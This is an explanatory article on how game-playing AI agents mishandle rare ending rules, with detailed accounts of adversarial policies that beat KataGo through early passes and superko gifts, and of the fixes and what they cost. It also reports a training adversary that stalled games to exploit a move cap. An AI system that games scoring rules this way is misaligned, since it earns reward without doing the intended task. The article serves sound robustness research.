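# How AI Agents Mishandle Rare Ending Rules: Time Limits, Repetition, Scoring and Cut-Off Episodes

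## How games and tasks end, and why rare endings are badly learned

Every game, and every task with a deadline, has rules that determine when it ends and how the result is settled. A chess game can end in checkmate, but it can also end because a position has come up three times, each side has made fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, or a player's clock has run out. Some of these rules decide almost no games, so AI agents that learn by practice get little experience with them. An agent can therefore outplay every human in ordinary positions and still go wrong when an uncommon rule settles the result, and an opponent who knows this can steer the game towards such an ending. Similar trouble appears in simulated robots that hit a step limit during training, and in language-model agents that run out of time or tokens (the word fragments they read and write) before handing in their work.

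### Termination, truncation and adjudication

An episode is one run of a game or task, from start to end. A termination happens when the state of the game or task ends the episode, as checkmate does in chess. A truncation happens when an outside limit, such as a player's clock running out, stops an episode that could have continued. Adjudication is the rule that turns the final state into a result. In chess, a player who runs out of time normally loses, even from a winning position, but gets a draw if the opponent could never give checkmate with the pieces left.

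A coding task has the same parts. Suppose a developer asks a language-model agent to repair a bug. Software called the harness runs the agent, passes its work on for scoring and enforces a budget, say 100 steps. If the agent declares the repair finished at step 60, the episode terminates. If the agent is still editing at step 100, the harness truncates the episode, and the result depends on the adjudication. One harness might run the tests on the files as they stand, so that a working repair passes even if the agent never submitted it, while another might count all unsubmitted work as a failure.

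*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used software library for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that reports termination and truncation as separate signals. The paper shows why the distinction matters with the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the end of the race is a termination, the agent does best to cross the line at full speed, even if it would crash a moment later, because nothing after the line counts. If the end is a truncation, the training treats the car as though it would keep racing, so the agent gives up some speed near the end for safety.

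The line between a termination and a timeout is not always clear. The fifty-move rule in chess looks like a time limit, but it is part of the game, and a draw under it counts as a termination as long as the state includes the move counter. If the agent's inputs leave the counter out, the draw comes without warning, as a timeout would.

### What a self-taught program learns

Most of the board-game programs that show the weakness descend from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by self-play, or playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a policy, which gives each possible move a probability, and a value estimate, which predicts the result from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.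 Before each move, the program uses both outputs to search ahead along promising lines, and it counts how often it visits each move. In a match, it plays the move with the most visits.

After each training game, the program compares its value estimate v for the game's positions with the result z, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error (z − v)².

AlphaZero was given the exact rules of each game, and its search used them to recognise and score finished games. It therefore scored an ending correctly whenever the search reached it. When the search stopped earlier, AlphaZero relied on a value estimate, whose accuracy depended on the games used to train it.

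### Frequency times loss

Let f be the share of games that a given rule decides. Let ℓ be the average loss when it does: the result that correct play would have brought, minus the result that the agent actually gets. Per game, the rule costs the agent

cost = f × ℓ.

Take a rule that decides 1 game in 10,000 and an agent that loses every one of those games, although correct play would have won them. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, ℓ is 1 and the cost is 0.0001, or 0.01 percentage points of win rate. On the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games, that is less than a tenth of a point between evenly matched players. Now suppose that an opponent can force the same situation in 90% of games. The loss ℓ stays at 1, f rises to 0.9, and the cost rises to as much as 90 percentage points. The agent is exactly the same in both calculations. ("As much as", because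 the agent would have lost some of those games anyway.)

Ordinary testing measures the first number. AlphaZero's published matches ran to 100 games each, and a 100-game match has about a 1% chance of including a 1-in-10,000 event. A tester would need about 30,000 games for a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) made the general point that standard evaluation in reinforcement learning is highly inefficient at detecting rare, catastrophic failures and can create a false sense of safety. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, in games with hidden information, an agent tested against a fixed set of opponents can score well by exploiting their quirks and still be easy for a different opponent to beat.

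Exploitability is the measure that lets the opponent choose f. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, write v\* for the result under best play by both sides, and v(π, σ) for the average result of an agent with policy π against an opponent σ. Then

exploitability(π) = v\* − min over σ of v(π, σ).

The opponent that reaches the minimum is called a best response. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) compute this gap for each player position and average the results. An exploitability of zero means no opponent can hold the agent's expected score below the value of the game.

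For games like chess and Go, in which nothing is hidden, the link to the earlier formula is exact. The agent's shortfall against any one opponent is the sum of f × ℓ over every situation where the agent errs, minus whatever the opponent loses through its own errors. An opponent who wants to reach an odd ending may have to make some poor moves to get there, which is worthwhile if the agent loses more at the ending than the opponent lost through those moves.

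Head-to-head results can hide these weaknesses even when the opponent is nearly perfect. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy is to choose at random, but a random player only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. Timbers and colleagues measured the same effect in Leduc poker, a tiny poker game that researchers use for testing. An almost unexploitable program beat a conventionally trained agent by 0.72 units a game, only about 30% of what a best response would have won. By exact calculation, the trained agent was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing moves at random.

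Exploitability also has a defect, which the same paper points out. A strong chess program with a single losing line and a program that always resigns are both maximally exploitable, though they are not equally good. It is also impossible to compute a true best response in a game the size of Go. Researchers therefore train an adversary, an agent whose only aim is to beat one fixed victim, and report how often it wins and how much effort it took. The adversary's result is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. One of their adversaries won by inducing KataGo to pass too early and lose when the score was counted.

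### How training makes endings rare

Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to unexploitable play, and that real self-play tends to find the easy exploits. Self-play can still miss weaknesses in rare endings, even after millions of games against an equally strong opponent, because both sides share one policy and one value estimate. If both misjudge an ending, neither is led to play towards it. Training pipelines further reduce the number of endings the program sees, mostly for good reasons of cost.

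Resignation is the plainest case. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind Go program that came before AlphaZero, resigned clearly lost games during self-play to save computation. It resigned when its value estimates for the current position and for the best available move both fell below a threshold. The system set this threshold to keep false positives, games the program could have won had it played on, below 5%. To measure them, the designers turned resignation off in 10% of self-play games and played those to the end. The other 90% could end before the board was scored. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar arrangement for a later chess run, in which the program played out 20% of its games and, in the other 80%, a side resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less.

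Resigning games early loses little information about ordinary positions, but it may lose a good deal about a rare ending rule, because the value estimate decides which games continue. For example, the weaker side in a chess game may be about to reach a fifty-move draw that the value estimate doesn't account for. The program resigns, the game enters the training data as a loss, and the loss confirms the mistaken estimate. Games played to the end supply corrections, but only at a tenth or a fifth of the full rate. The false-positive check is unlikely to help, because it pools all kinds of games, and a rule that would rescue 1 game in 10,000 falls far below a 5% tolerance.

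Length caps stop games that run too long. AlphaGo Zero stopped any game that reached 722 moves, twice the number of points on the board, and scored the position by the Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computers that treats every stone still on the board as alive. Its tournament and evaluation games used Chinese rules, so training and testing games were scored differently. AlphaZero kept the same practice for Go. In chess and shogi, Silver and colleagues set the maximum by typical game length and scored every game that exceeded it as a draw, whoever was ahead. McGrath and colleagues capped games in their chess run at 512 plies, a ply being one move by one side.

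Self-play also explores openings much more than unusual endgames. In AlphaGo Zero's self-play, and in the later chess run, the program chose among good moves at random for only roughly the first thirty moves. After that, it always played the move its search had visited most, so only noise in the search could vary its play.

The rare endings that do reach the training data add little to the average error. If the value estimate is +1 and the game ends at −1, the squared error is 4, the largest possible. If 1 training position in 10,000 is like this, these positions add only 0.0004 to the average. By comparison, an evenly balanced position with an estimate of 0 has a squared error of 1 whenever somebody wins the game, however well the network has learned. Old examples are also discarded. AlphaGo Zero trained on its most recent 500,000 games, so at any moment an ending that occurs in 1 game in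 10,000 would appear in about 50 of them.

Timbers and colleagues found an apparent example of this in Go. They trained their own copy of AlphaZero, then an adversary to play against it. The adversary did not pass until the board was almost full. Both players then passed, which ends a game of Go, and the adversary won on the count, although AlphaZero had predicted its own win until the end. Human players would have removed the dead stones (those that could not escape capture) and given AlphaZero the win, but most Go software does not do this. Their best guess is that AlphaZero had seen such boards only at the very start of self-play, when its games were still close to random, and had since forgotten that these positions were losses.

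Search did not reliably save the program from losing. The policy gave passing such a low probability that the search did not explore it until the very end of the game, when the estimated value of passing was 1.0, a certain win. Enough search lowered the estimate, in one case to 0.23, but passing had already received so many visits that the program still chose it. In a later version of this work, Wang and colleagues report that the adversary won 90% of games against the victim without search and 65% against the victim with 800 visits per move.

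Matches used to show a program's strength also often stop before the game is played out. In AlphaZero's 100-game matches, both sides could resign, and AlphaZero did so when its chance of winning fell to 5%. For shogi, the testers also set the opposing program to play without the entering-king rule, which lets a player whose king has reached the far side of the board win on points.

### Three kinds of failure

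An agent may mishandle an ending because it cannot observe the state the rule depends on. AlphaZero's Go network received the stones from the last eight positions and the colour to play, but no move counter. Late in an over-long training game, the input would not show whether the cap on game length was one move away or three hundred. Minimising squared error pushes the network's estimate towards the average result of all the games that look alike, so more training cannot remove the error. An agent that works to a deadline without a clock has the same problem, and the remedy is to supply the missing information.

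Other agents receive the information they need but lack experience with the ending. AlphaZero's chess network received the repetition count, the number of moves without progress and the total move count. Whether it learned what a no-progress count of 95 implies depends on how many of its games got that far with something still at stake. If the guess by Timbers and colleagues is right, the Go agent they attacked is another example, since it could see the whole losing board. Adding another input would not help such an agent, which needs more episodes that reach the ending or an adversary that repeatedly forces it there.

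The remaining kind is harder to spot because the agent has met the rule in training and learned from it, but the reward was misleading. When training scores every over-long chess game as a draw, a player one move from checkmate at the cap gets the same 0 as a player in an even position. A network that receives the total move count can learn that, near the cap, even a crushing advantage is worth only a draw. This is correct under the training cap but false in a tournament without one. Silver and colleagues report no harm from the practice, and with a generous cap there may have been none. But where such a reward does mislead the agent, extra practice makes it worse, and the fix has to change how training scores the ending.

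These causes can occur together. AlphaGo Zero's network received no input about the 722-move cap, and games most likely reached the cap very rarely once the program played well. Separating the causes requires an experiment that changes one thing at a time (the inputs, the number of episodes that reach the ending, or the reward) and then retests the agent under the rule it got wrong.

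## Go: a program that passes too early and loses on the count

Two Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Passing is therefore risky, because the opponent can pass in reply and have the game scored on the current position.

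### Two ways to count the same board

When people finish a game of Go, the board usually still holds dead stones that nobody has captured. The players agree on which stones are dead, remove them and count. If they disagree about a group, they play on. Under the Chinese rules on KGS, a Go server, they do this by undoing the ending and playing the position out.

Software needs rules that it can apply without any such agreement. Many programs use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which John Tromp and Bill Taylor set out in *The game of Go* (2014). Each player scores one point for every stone on the board, plus one for every empty point that reaches only that player's stones. An empty point reaches a stone if a path of neighbouring empty points leads to it. White usually gets a few extra points, called komi, for moving second. Empty points that reach both colours count for nobody, so a single stray enemy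 stone can cancel a whole territory, even if the stone is certain to die. (For human players, Tromp and Taylor offer an amendment that lets them agree on dead stones after two passes.)

The choice of method often changes only the margin. In an example from the University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained*, Black wins by 3 points if a dead white stone stays on the board and by 6 if the players remove it. In the following 5×5 position without komi, the choice changes the winner.

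```
    a b c d e
5   . B W . .
4   . B W . .
3   . B W . B
2   . B W . .
1   . B W . .
```

White has walled off the two columns on the right, and the black stone at e3 has no hope of surviving there.

| Count | Black | White | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead stone removed by agreement | 5 stones + 5 empty points = 10 | 5 stones + 10 empty points = 15 | White by 5 |
| Tromp-Taylor, board as it stands | 6 stones + 5 empty points = 11 | 5 stones + 0 empty points = 5 | Black by 6 |

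Suppose it is White's turn. White can capture the stone by playing d3, e2 and e4. These moves don't lower White's score, since a white stone scores the same as the empty white point it fills. If White passes instead, Black passes too and wins.

### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues got KataGo to make this mistake on a full-sized board. They built their adversary from KataGo's own training software but replaced self-play with games against a frozen copy of KataGo. Because that copy never changed, the adversary could keep exploiting any mistake it found. It trained only on positions where it was its turn to move, so that it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It could run KataGo's network on any position and read the output, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but it had no access to the weights, the network's internal numbers.

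The adversary began as a small network with random weights and 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest victim. A random player loses almost every game to KataGo, which leaves it little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started with a weaker opponent, a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training, and moved on to a later version each time the adversary won more than half its games. The last of the six versions, which they call Latest, was the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time.

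The adversary also learned from the games it lost. A KataGo network learns to predict the winner, the final score and the owner of each point on the board (Wu, 2019, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*), so even a heavy defeat shows which parts of the board the loser held.

The adversary also needed a different way of looking ahead. In self-play, a program predicts its opponent's replies with its own policy, which makes sense when the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary had to predict KataGo's moves, including the bad ones. Wang and colleagues tried two methods:

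- A-MCTS-S draws KataGo's replies directly from KataGo's policy. This is cheap, and it fits a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches.
- A-MCTS-R runs KataGo's own search every time the adversary's search reaches a position where KataGo is to move. This predicts a searching victim much better, but it multiplies the cost by the number of visits the victim uses.

They trained the adversary with the cheap method, against victims that did not search.

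### What the adversary does, and how often it works

The project's web page *Pass attack* describes the resulting strategy. The adversary builds a modest territory in one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, and then places weak stones inside KataGo's area. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but its value estimate is close to a certain win, and it passes. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The corner contains no KataGo stones, so all of it counts for the adversary. The weak stones prevent KataGo's unsecured territory from counting, just as the stone at e3 does to White's in the small example.

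Against Latest without search, the adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%). Without search, KataGo chooses moves directly from its policy network, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work on one graphics processor, here an Nvidia V100). That is 0.13% of the compute used to train Latest, which they estimate at 15,881 GPU-days or more.

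They then examined 250 games to see how KataGo lost. It passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the other 3, in which it did not pass. After its last move in every game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by 134.5 points when it was one pass away from losing by 86, an error of about 220 points on a board with 361 intersections.

The adversary otherwise plays very poorly. Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a Go novice, beat it by 314.5 points as White and 253.5 as Black, according to the project's *Human games* page.

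Wang and colleagues also beat KataGo with much simpler scripts. Each script followed a fixed recipe, such as placing stones at random around the edge of the board, and passed whenever KataGo had passed and a second pass would win. The edge script won 45% of its games as White against Latest without search. The earlier version of KataGo, a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to the edge script and to a script that played entirely at random. The scripts won mostly because of komi and almost never won as Black, whereas the trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points.

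Its skill was also narrow. As it continued training against Latest, its win rate against the earlier version, its first opponent, fell to around 22%. KataGo evidently tended to pass too early through much of its training, but the positions that triggered these early passes changed.

### Why looking one pass ahead is enough

With even a little search, KataGo mostly stops making the mistake. At 8 visits per move, the adversary still won 88% of games when it used A-MCTS-R to model KataGo's search, but only 15% when it used A-MCTS-S. At 16 visits even A-MCTS-R won only 8%, and from 32 visits upwards the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo. (An early workshop abstract, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, gave more than 50% against a KataGo with near-superhuman search. The final paper reports nothing like this for the pass attack.)

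A tester who had tried only the method that used less compute, which won 15% of games against KataGo at 8 visits, might have wrongly concluded that 8 visits made KataGo fairly safe. The method with a better model of KataGo won 88% of games at the same number of visits.

Search helps because KataGo, like AlphaZero, scores a finished game by the rules instead of the network's value estimate, which is badly wrong in these games. The search only has to reach KataGo's pass followed by the adversary's to find that passing loses.

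It may take several visits to get that far. Wu gives the formula that KataGo uses to decide which move c to explore next:

priority(c) = V(c) + 1.1 × P(c) × √(total visits) / (1 + N(c)).

Here V(c) is the average value found so far for the player making the move, P(c) is the probability the policy gives the move, and N(c) is its number of visits so far. The total covers all moves available in that position.

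In the position after KataGo passes, the network rates the adversary's replies as almost equally hopeless, so V barely differs between them and, as Wu notes, visits go to moves roughly in proportion to P. If the policy gives a second pass a probability of 10%, the search may need about ten visits to try it. Once tried, the pass turns out to win the game for the adversary, so its V jumps to the maximum, later visits keep returning to it, and the average value of KataGo's own pass drops sharply. For instance, ten visits worth +0.99 followed by ten worth −1 average about zero. A move that captures a weak stone still looks almost certain to win, so the search switches to that. With only 8 visits, KataGo may have to choose before the search has tried the second pass.

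Instead of relying on search, a program could count the board before every pass as though the opponent had already passed in reply, and play on if the count showed a loss. More search does not always help as much as it did here. The AlphaZero copy that was vulnerable to a similar trick still lost most of its games at 800 visits per move.

Passes inside the search can also cause problems. KataGo's release notes, *Various bugfixes for search and training*, describe positions that the network badly misjudges and that search would normally correct. If the search tried a pass there, a pass in reply could delay or prevent the correction. The release added a workaround that KataGo's developers call a "crude hack". The release also made the search take more account of whether the rules require players to capture dead stones before the game ends.

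### The repair and its price

Wang and colleagues corrected the fault with a fixed rule that works even without search. The program may pass only if it has no legal moves or if all of them lie inside its own pass-alive territory.

The term "pass-alive" comes from KataGo's rules documentation. A group is pass-alive if the opponent cannot capture it even when its owner passes every turn. An area is a player's pass-alive territory if all of that player's groups bordering it are pass-alive and at most one point inside it is not next to one of those groups.

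White's wall in the small example fails this test. If White kept passing, Black could fill the right-hand side and eventually capture the whole wall. If White instead adds stones at d2, e2, d4 and e4, it has a pair of empty points at the top (d5 and e5) and another at the bottom (d1 and e1). Black cannot fill both pairs, because completing either one would be suicide while White still had an open point in the other. This makes White's group pass-alive and the space around e3 pass-alive territory. Under the repair, a program playing White would have to keep playing until it reached a position like this, where passing is safe. Even if the stone at e3 stayed on the board, White would lead by 13 points to 11.

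The rule also forbids the program from playing inside its own pass-alive territory. Otherwise, a program that was not allowed to pass might fill in its own safe areas until they were no longer safe.

After the repair, the adversary lost every game against Latest, in one test of 1,000 games and another of 1,600. This confirms that it had been winning because Latest passed too early.

The repair made the program slightly weaker. Against the unrepaired version, the repaired one won 456 of 1,000 games when neither used search and 461 of 1,000 when both used 2,048 visits per move. Komi was 6.5 points, so no game could be tied and the repaired version must have lost the rest, a deficit of roughly 30 Elo points. Wang and colleagues call the two versions about equally strong. That is a fair description, but two evenly matched players would produce a result this lopsided in fewer than 2% of 1,000-game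 matches, so the small loss of strength is probably real.

In a position called seki, opposing groups share their last empty points, and whoever plays there first loses stones. The right move is often to pass, but the repair that prevents KataGo from losing through one kind of bad pass also forbids this one. In one example from the paper, the unrepaired KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the repaired version plays into the seki and loses by 25.5. Wang and colleagues found this weakness when another adversary, started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up such positions repeatedly. This adversary beat the repaired version but lost to the original. The repair also made KataGo tiresome for human opponents, because it kept playing long after the game was decided.

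A new adversary trained against the repaired program learned the cyclic attack, in which it lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captures the ring. This attack won 95.7% of games against the repaired KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, and it does not depend on how the game ends or is scored.

### Failure or technicality?

Many Go players saw the pass attack as a trick with the scoring. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS* (2022), a thread on the Online Go Server forum, one player described it as "winning on some technicality". Others pointed out that every ruleset on that server includes a stage for removing dead stones. KataGo would easily win the attack's example games if the players removed the dead stones.

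Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, made a more technical objection in a Reddit thread, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*. Wu had written that KataGo's self-play used Tromp-Taylor rules, except that players did not have to capture enemy stones inside pass-alive territory. Pelrine argued that the attack exploited this difference. If training had let KataGo leave dead stones on the board and the test then penalized it for doing so, KataGo had played correctly by the rules it was trained on.

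Adam Gleave, one of the paper's authors, replied that the team had used KataGo's own scoring code unchanged. He added that pass-alive territory is much narrower than what a Go player would call safe territory. In the example game, KataGo's area did not qualify because Black could have captured the surrounding white stones if White had kept passing.

Pelrine then asked why the adversary's corner should count, since it was not pass-alive either. If neither side had territory, KataGo, playing White, ought to win on komi. Gleave explained that the corner counted because it contained no white stones. Pass-alive status only determines which enemy stones come off the board before the count, and territory without enemy stones scores as usual. Pelrine largely accepted this, agreeing that there was "something more than just an exploit against the rules going on", and later became a co-author of the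 paper.

KataGo's full scoring rules support Gleave's account. In self-play games with this type of scoring, the program first removes any stones inside the opponent's pass-alive territory. It then counts everything else as it stands, without removing other dead stones. The exemption Pelrine had in mind therefore existed but did not cover these positions. A self-play game that ended on the same board, under the same rules, would have entered KataGo's training data as a loss.

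KataGo also has optional settings that make it pass earlier, as a courtesy to human opponents, and some critics suspected that these caused the early passes. Wang and colleagues had switched them off. The effect of search also suggests that the passes were mistakes. If KataGo had been playing correctly by more lenient rules, looking further ahead would have confirmed that passing was safe. Instead, a few dozen visits of search were enough to make it play on.

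The attack shows only that KataGo's network gave a wildly wrong answer under rules it had trained on. The critics are still right that it does not show KataGo misjudging who controls the board in the sense that matters to human players, and that it poses no threat to anyone who runs the program with a normal amount of search.

Early passes also cause problems on servers where people play. A moderator in the OGS thread recalled that a couple of years earlier, a cheat had found a way to make a bot pass too soon and had used it from several accounts. When a second person started copying the trick, the moderator took the affected bots offline. The fix was fairly easy, and the bots were back within days.

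### Why training did not prevent it

KataGo trained under many rulesets, and its network receives the current one as an input, so it had the information it needed. But two passes did not have the same consequence under every ruleset. Under territory scoring, the method used in Japan, KataGo's rules add two clean-up phases after the passes, in which players can capture dead stones without losing points. An early pass in those games was usually harmless, and the habit of passing early may have carried over to games where it was not. Wang and colleagues report Wu's estimate that the exact rules of their test made up a few percent of the training data, or perhaps 10 to 20% counting rulesets that differ only in details irrelevant to the attack.

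Search may also have hidden the fault during training. KataGo used at least 100 visits for each move in self-play, and the pass attack stops working at 32 visits. If the network favored passing too early in a training game, search would probably have prevented the pass, and the game would have finished normally. The training data would then have included few games lost this way.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that the adversary's games are very different from those KataGo played against itself in training. Their best evidence is the adversary's network, which is far smaller than KataGo's. Near the end of the games, its predicted chance of winning averaged 98.6% across all 250, and the adversary won 98.8% of them. A small network can evaluate these positions accurately when its training games include enough of them.

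## Go: a recapture forbidden by the repetition rule

Suppose Black captures a single white stone in Go, and the only empty point next to the capturing stone is the one where the white stone stood. White could play there, take the black stone and restore the earlier position, and the players could repeat this forever. Go players call this a ko, and the rules forbid White to recapture immediately. White must first play elsewhere, ideally a ko threat, a move serious enough that Black has to answer it. White may then recapture, because the board has changed.

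Longer loops are possible too, and rulebooks disagree about them. An adversary trained against KataGo learned to win games by drawing it into one.

### Three versions of the ban

KataGo can play under any of three repetition rules:

- Simple ko forbids a move that recreates the situation at the start of the opponent's previous turn.
- Positional superko forbids a move that recreates any earlier arrangement of stones.
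- Situational superko forbids a move that recreates any earlier arrangement with the same player to move next.

Passing is always legal.

The rules differ on a sequence called "sending two, receiving one" (or "returning one"), and the difference matters most when a group's life depends on it. A group needs two separate empty spaces, called eyes, to be safe, and a surrounded group with only one is usually dead.

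In the position below, Black has just moved and it is White's turn.

```
    a b c d e
5   . . W . .
4   W W W W W
3   W W W W W
2   W B B B B
1   . W . B .
```

Black's group has one eye, at e1, and the white stone at b1 stops it from making another. White can force the capture of the whole group by playing a1, c1 and e1 in that order. But suppose White starts with c1 instead.

| Turn | Move | Bottom row afterwards | Next to play |
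|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | `. W . B .` | White |
| 1 | White c1, threatening to capture the group at e1 | `. W W B .` | Black |
| 2 | Black a1, capturing the stones at b1 and c1 | `B . . B .` | White |
| 3 | White b1, capturing the stone at a1 | `. W . B .` | Black |

White's last move restores the starting arrangement, so positional superko forbids it. Situational superko allows it, because White was to move at the start and Black is to move now. Simple ko also allows it, because it bans only a return to the position at the start of Black's previous turn, when White had two stones in the row.

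If the recapture is legal, White has gained nothing by the detour, because the stones stand as they did before and it is Black's turn. If it is illegal, White has to play somewhere else, and Black plays b1, which connects the stone at a1 to the group and gives the group two eyes, at c1 and e1. White would have controlled all 25 points of the board but now leads by only 16 to 9, a swing of 18 points. A ko threat would have let White recapture legally, because an exchange of moves elsewhere makes the whole board different from the starting one, but White has no ko threats on this small board.

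The two superko rules differ only when a loop takes an odd number of turns. Players alternate, so if the board repeats after an even number of turns, the same player is to move, and both rules forbid the repetition. An ordinary ko repeats after two turns, which simple ko also forbids. Three kos at once can produce a six-turn loop, which only the superko rules forbid. The loop called "sending two, receiving one" takes three turns, so only positional superko forbids the last recapture.

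According to KataGo's rules documentation, the written Chinese rules appear to require positional superko, but many Chinese tournaments use simple ko and ban "sending two, receiving one" with a separate rule. The Go servers OGS and KGS apply positional superko to games under Chinese rules.

### Why training seldom teaches the difference

*Superko in KGS Computer Go Tournaments* lists only eleven games between 2005 and 2017, out of more than a thousand, that ended because positional superko stopped a program from making its chosen move. One program resigned and the other ten ran out of time. Four of the eleven programs had been winning. Most of the games involved "sending two, receiving one", and situational superko would have allowed the recapture in all of those.

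Those programs handled the rule badly, yet they lost a won game because of it only about four times in a thousand. A network that learns from self-play has even less to learn from. In nearly every training game, the three rules permit the same moves and lead to the same result. When the two-stone sequence comes up, the ban changes the outcome only if a group's life depends on the recapture and the player who needs it has no adequate ko threat. A strong player also has little reason to give away the two stones, so games lost through this mistake should be even rarer.

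KataGo's developer, David Wu, expected no trouble here. The rules documentation says that a network trained under simple ko should work fine, "for all practical purposes", in a program that bans the sequence. While drafting the rules, Wu also wrote in the forum thread *KataGo planned rules*, under the name lightvector, that he could accept a one-point mistake in a position that would almost never happen, because it would probably come up too rarely for the network to judge it accurately anyway. That is sensible in ordinary games, but less so when an opponent can create the position and the error loses a whole group.

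### The gift attack

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked KataGo's strongest network of December 2023 by training an adversary with Wang and colleagues' method. They started from an early version of the adversary behind the cyclic attack, saved before it had discovered that attack, to encourage it to find a new one. During training, they raised the victim's search in steps from 4 visits per move to 512. In total, training the adversary took about 6% of the compute used to train the victim.

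The adversary first found a different way to exploit an ending rule. Tseng and colleagues had capped training games at 900 moves and scored any game that reached the cap on the board as it stood. The adversary learned to prolong games with ko fights until 59% of them reached the cap. The researchers worried that it might stall in positions that would win if scored early but lose if played out, so they began to count games that reached the cap as losses for the adversary. This reduced the share to 22%. They then made reaching the cap worse for the adversary than the heaviest possible ordinary defeat, and the share fell to zero.

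The strategy that eventually emerged is the gift attack. The adversary places stones inside the victim's territory, where correct play would capture them, and builds shapes like the one in the small example. The victim then needlessly adds a second stone to a lone one, and the adversary captures both. Positional superko forbids the victim from recapturing, which gives the adversary time to complete an eye and save a group that should have died.

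The project's web page *Positional adversarial training* describes a sample game in which the victim plays White. By move 24, the victim's estimated chance of winning is 98%, partly because the adversary has played many poor moves. At moves 117 and 127, the adversary enters White's territory with stones that White should eventually capture.

The victim first offers two stones at move 206. This doesn't matter yet, and the victim makes similar offers over the following moves, both there and on the left side. At move 263 the adversary completes an eye at the top of the board, so the same offer would now give its group a second eye. The victim offers the two stones again at move 344, the adversary captures them at 345, and superko forbids the recapture at 346. The adversary secures the second eye at move 347, which saves the group. The victim still seems to be ahead, but at move 366 it makes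 another offer on the left side that decides the game, and the adversary wins by 10.5 points.

The adversary won 91% of its games against the victim at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the victim's network plays above the highest human rating on record at just 64 visits, so the gift attack, unlike the pass attack, beat KataGo at superhuman strength. The adversary used 600 visits, but looking further ahead does not fully explain its wins. With no search at all, this adversary and two others each still won between 13% and 29% of their games.

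An amateur could refute the attack by declining to give the stones away. In the small example, this means playing a1 before c1.

### More search, and a human attacker

The attack does not survive much more search. Its win rate falls off sharply once the victim has more than 1,024 visits.

Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used the attack successfully against KataGo at 1 visit, without a computer's help. Playing White, Pelrine prepared three places where KataGo might make a gift. KataGo offered one at move 177, but Pelrine did not accept it immediately because KataGo was threatening four white stones nearby. Two later gifts, at moves 193 and 215, each revived a white group, and KataGo resigned soon afterwards. Getting KataGo to blunder was fairly easy, but it was hard to keep its lead small enough for the blunders to matter. In some earlier attempts, Pelrine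 had received a gift and still not had enough points to win.

Several attempts failed at 256 and 512 visits. Pelrine could still build the shapes and keep the rest of the board quiet, but KataGo did not blunder.

Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attack works only when the value of moves elsewhere on the board falls within a narrow range, which shrinks as the number of visits grows. If those moves are too valuable, the victim plays them instead of the gift. If they are not valuable enough, the adversary has nothing better to play elsewhere either, so the victim's search concentrates on the adversary's local reply and finds the danger, which is only a few moves away. A trained adversary can probably balance the whole board more finely than a person can, up to a point. This hypothesis fits both the human failures at 256 visits and the adversary's own decline after 1,024.

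### What remains unexplained

The hypothesis concerns when search catches the mistake, but doesn't explain why the network favours the move, and Tseng and colleagues call the gift strange. KataGo had trained with superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko makes illegal. Failure to account for the ban cannot alone explain the gift, because the gift would not have helped the victim even if the recapture had been legal.

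The input can mark the forbidden recapture only after Black's capture, which is too late to prevent the mistake. In the small example, when White considers c1, the later recapture point b1 still holds a white stone, so there is no illegal move there to mark. However, the recapture would repeat the board the network sees when it chooses the gift, so in principle the network has the information it needs to foresee the ban. Too little experience is therefore a more likely cause than missing information.

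The sample game suggests one way the habit could have survived training. Where no group's life is at stake, giving away the two stones loses almost nothing. According to KataGo's documentation, the loop loses no points when stones on the board count towards the score, as they did here. Late in a game, with nothing urgent left to play, giving the stones away is then about as good as passing, so self-play would hardly discourage it. In the sample game, it was harmless in this way from move 206 until the adversary made its eye at move 263. Nobody has tested this explanation, which would require an experiment on the network.

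KataGo's developer explained the cyclic attack similarly in a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. The developer wrote that a simple way of judging whether groups are safe would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so it is not surprising that training failed to produce a more correct one.

### Does training on chosen positions repair only what it covers?

The victim had already received some training against the cyclic attack. Since December 2022, Wu had been starting some of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. Such games made up 0.08% of the total at first and later a few tenths of a percent. This method addresses rarity directly, since training no longer has to wait for self-play to produce the position.

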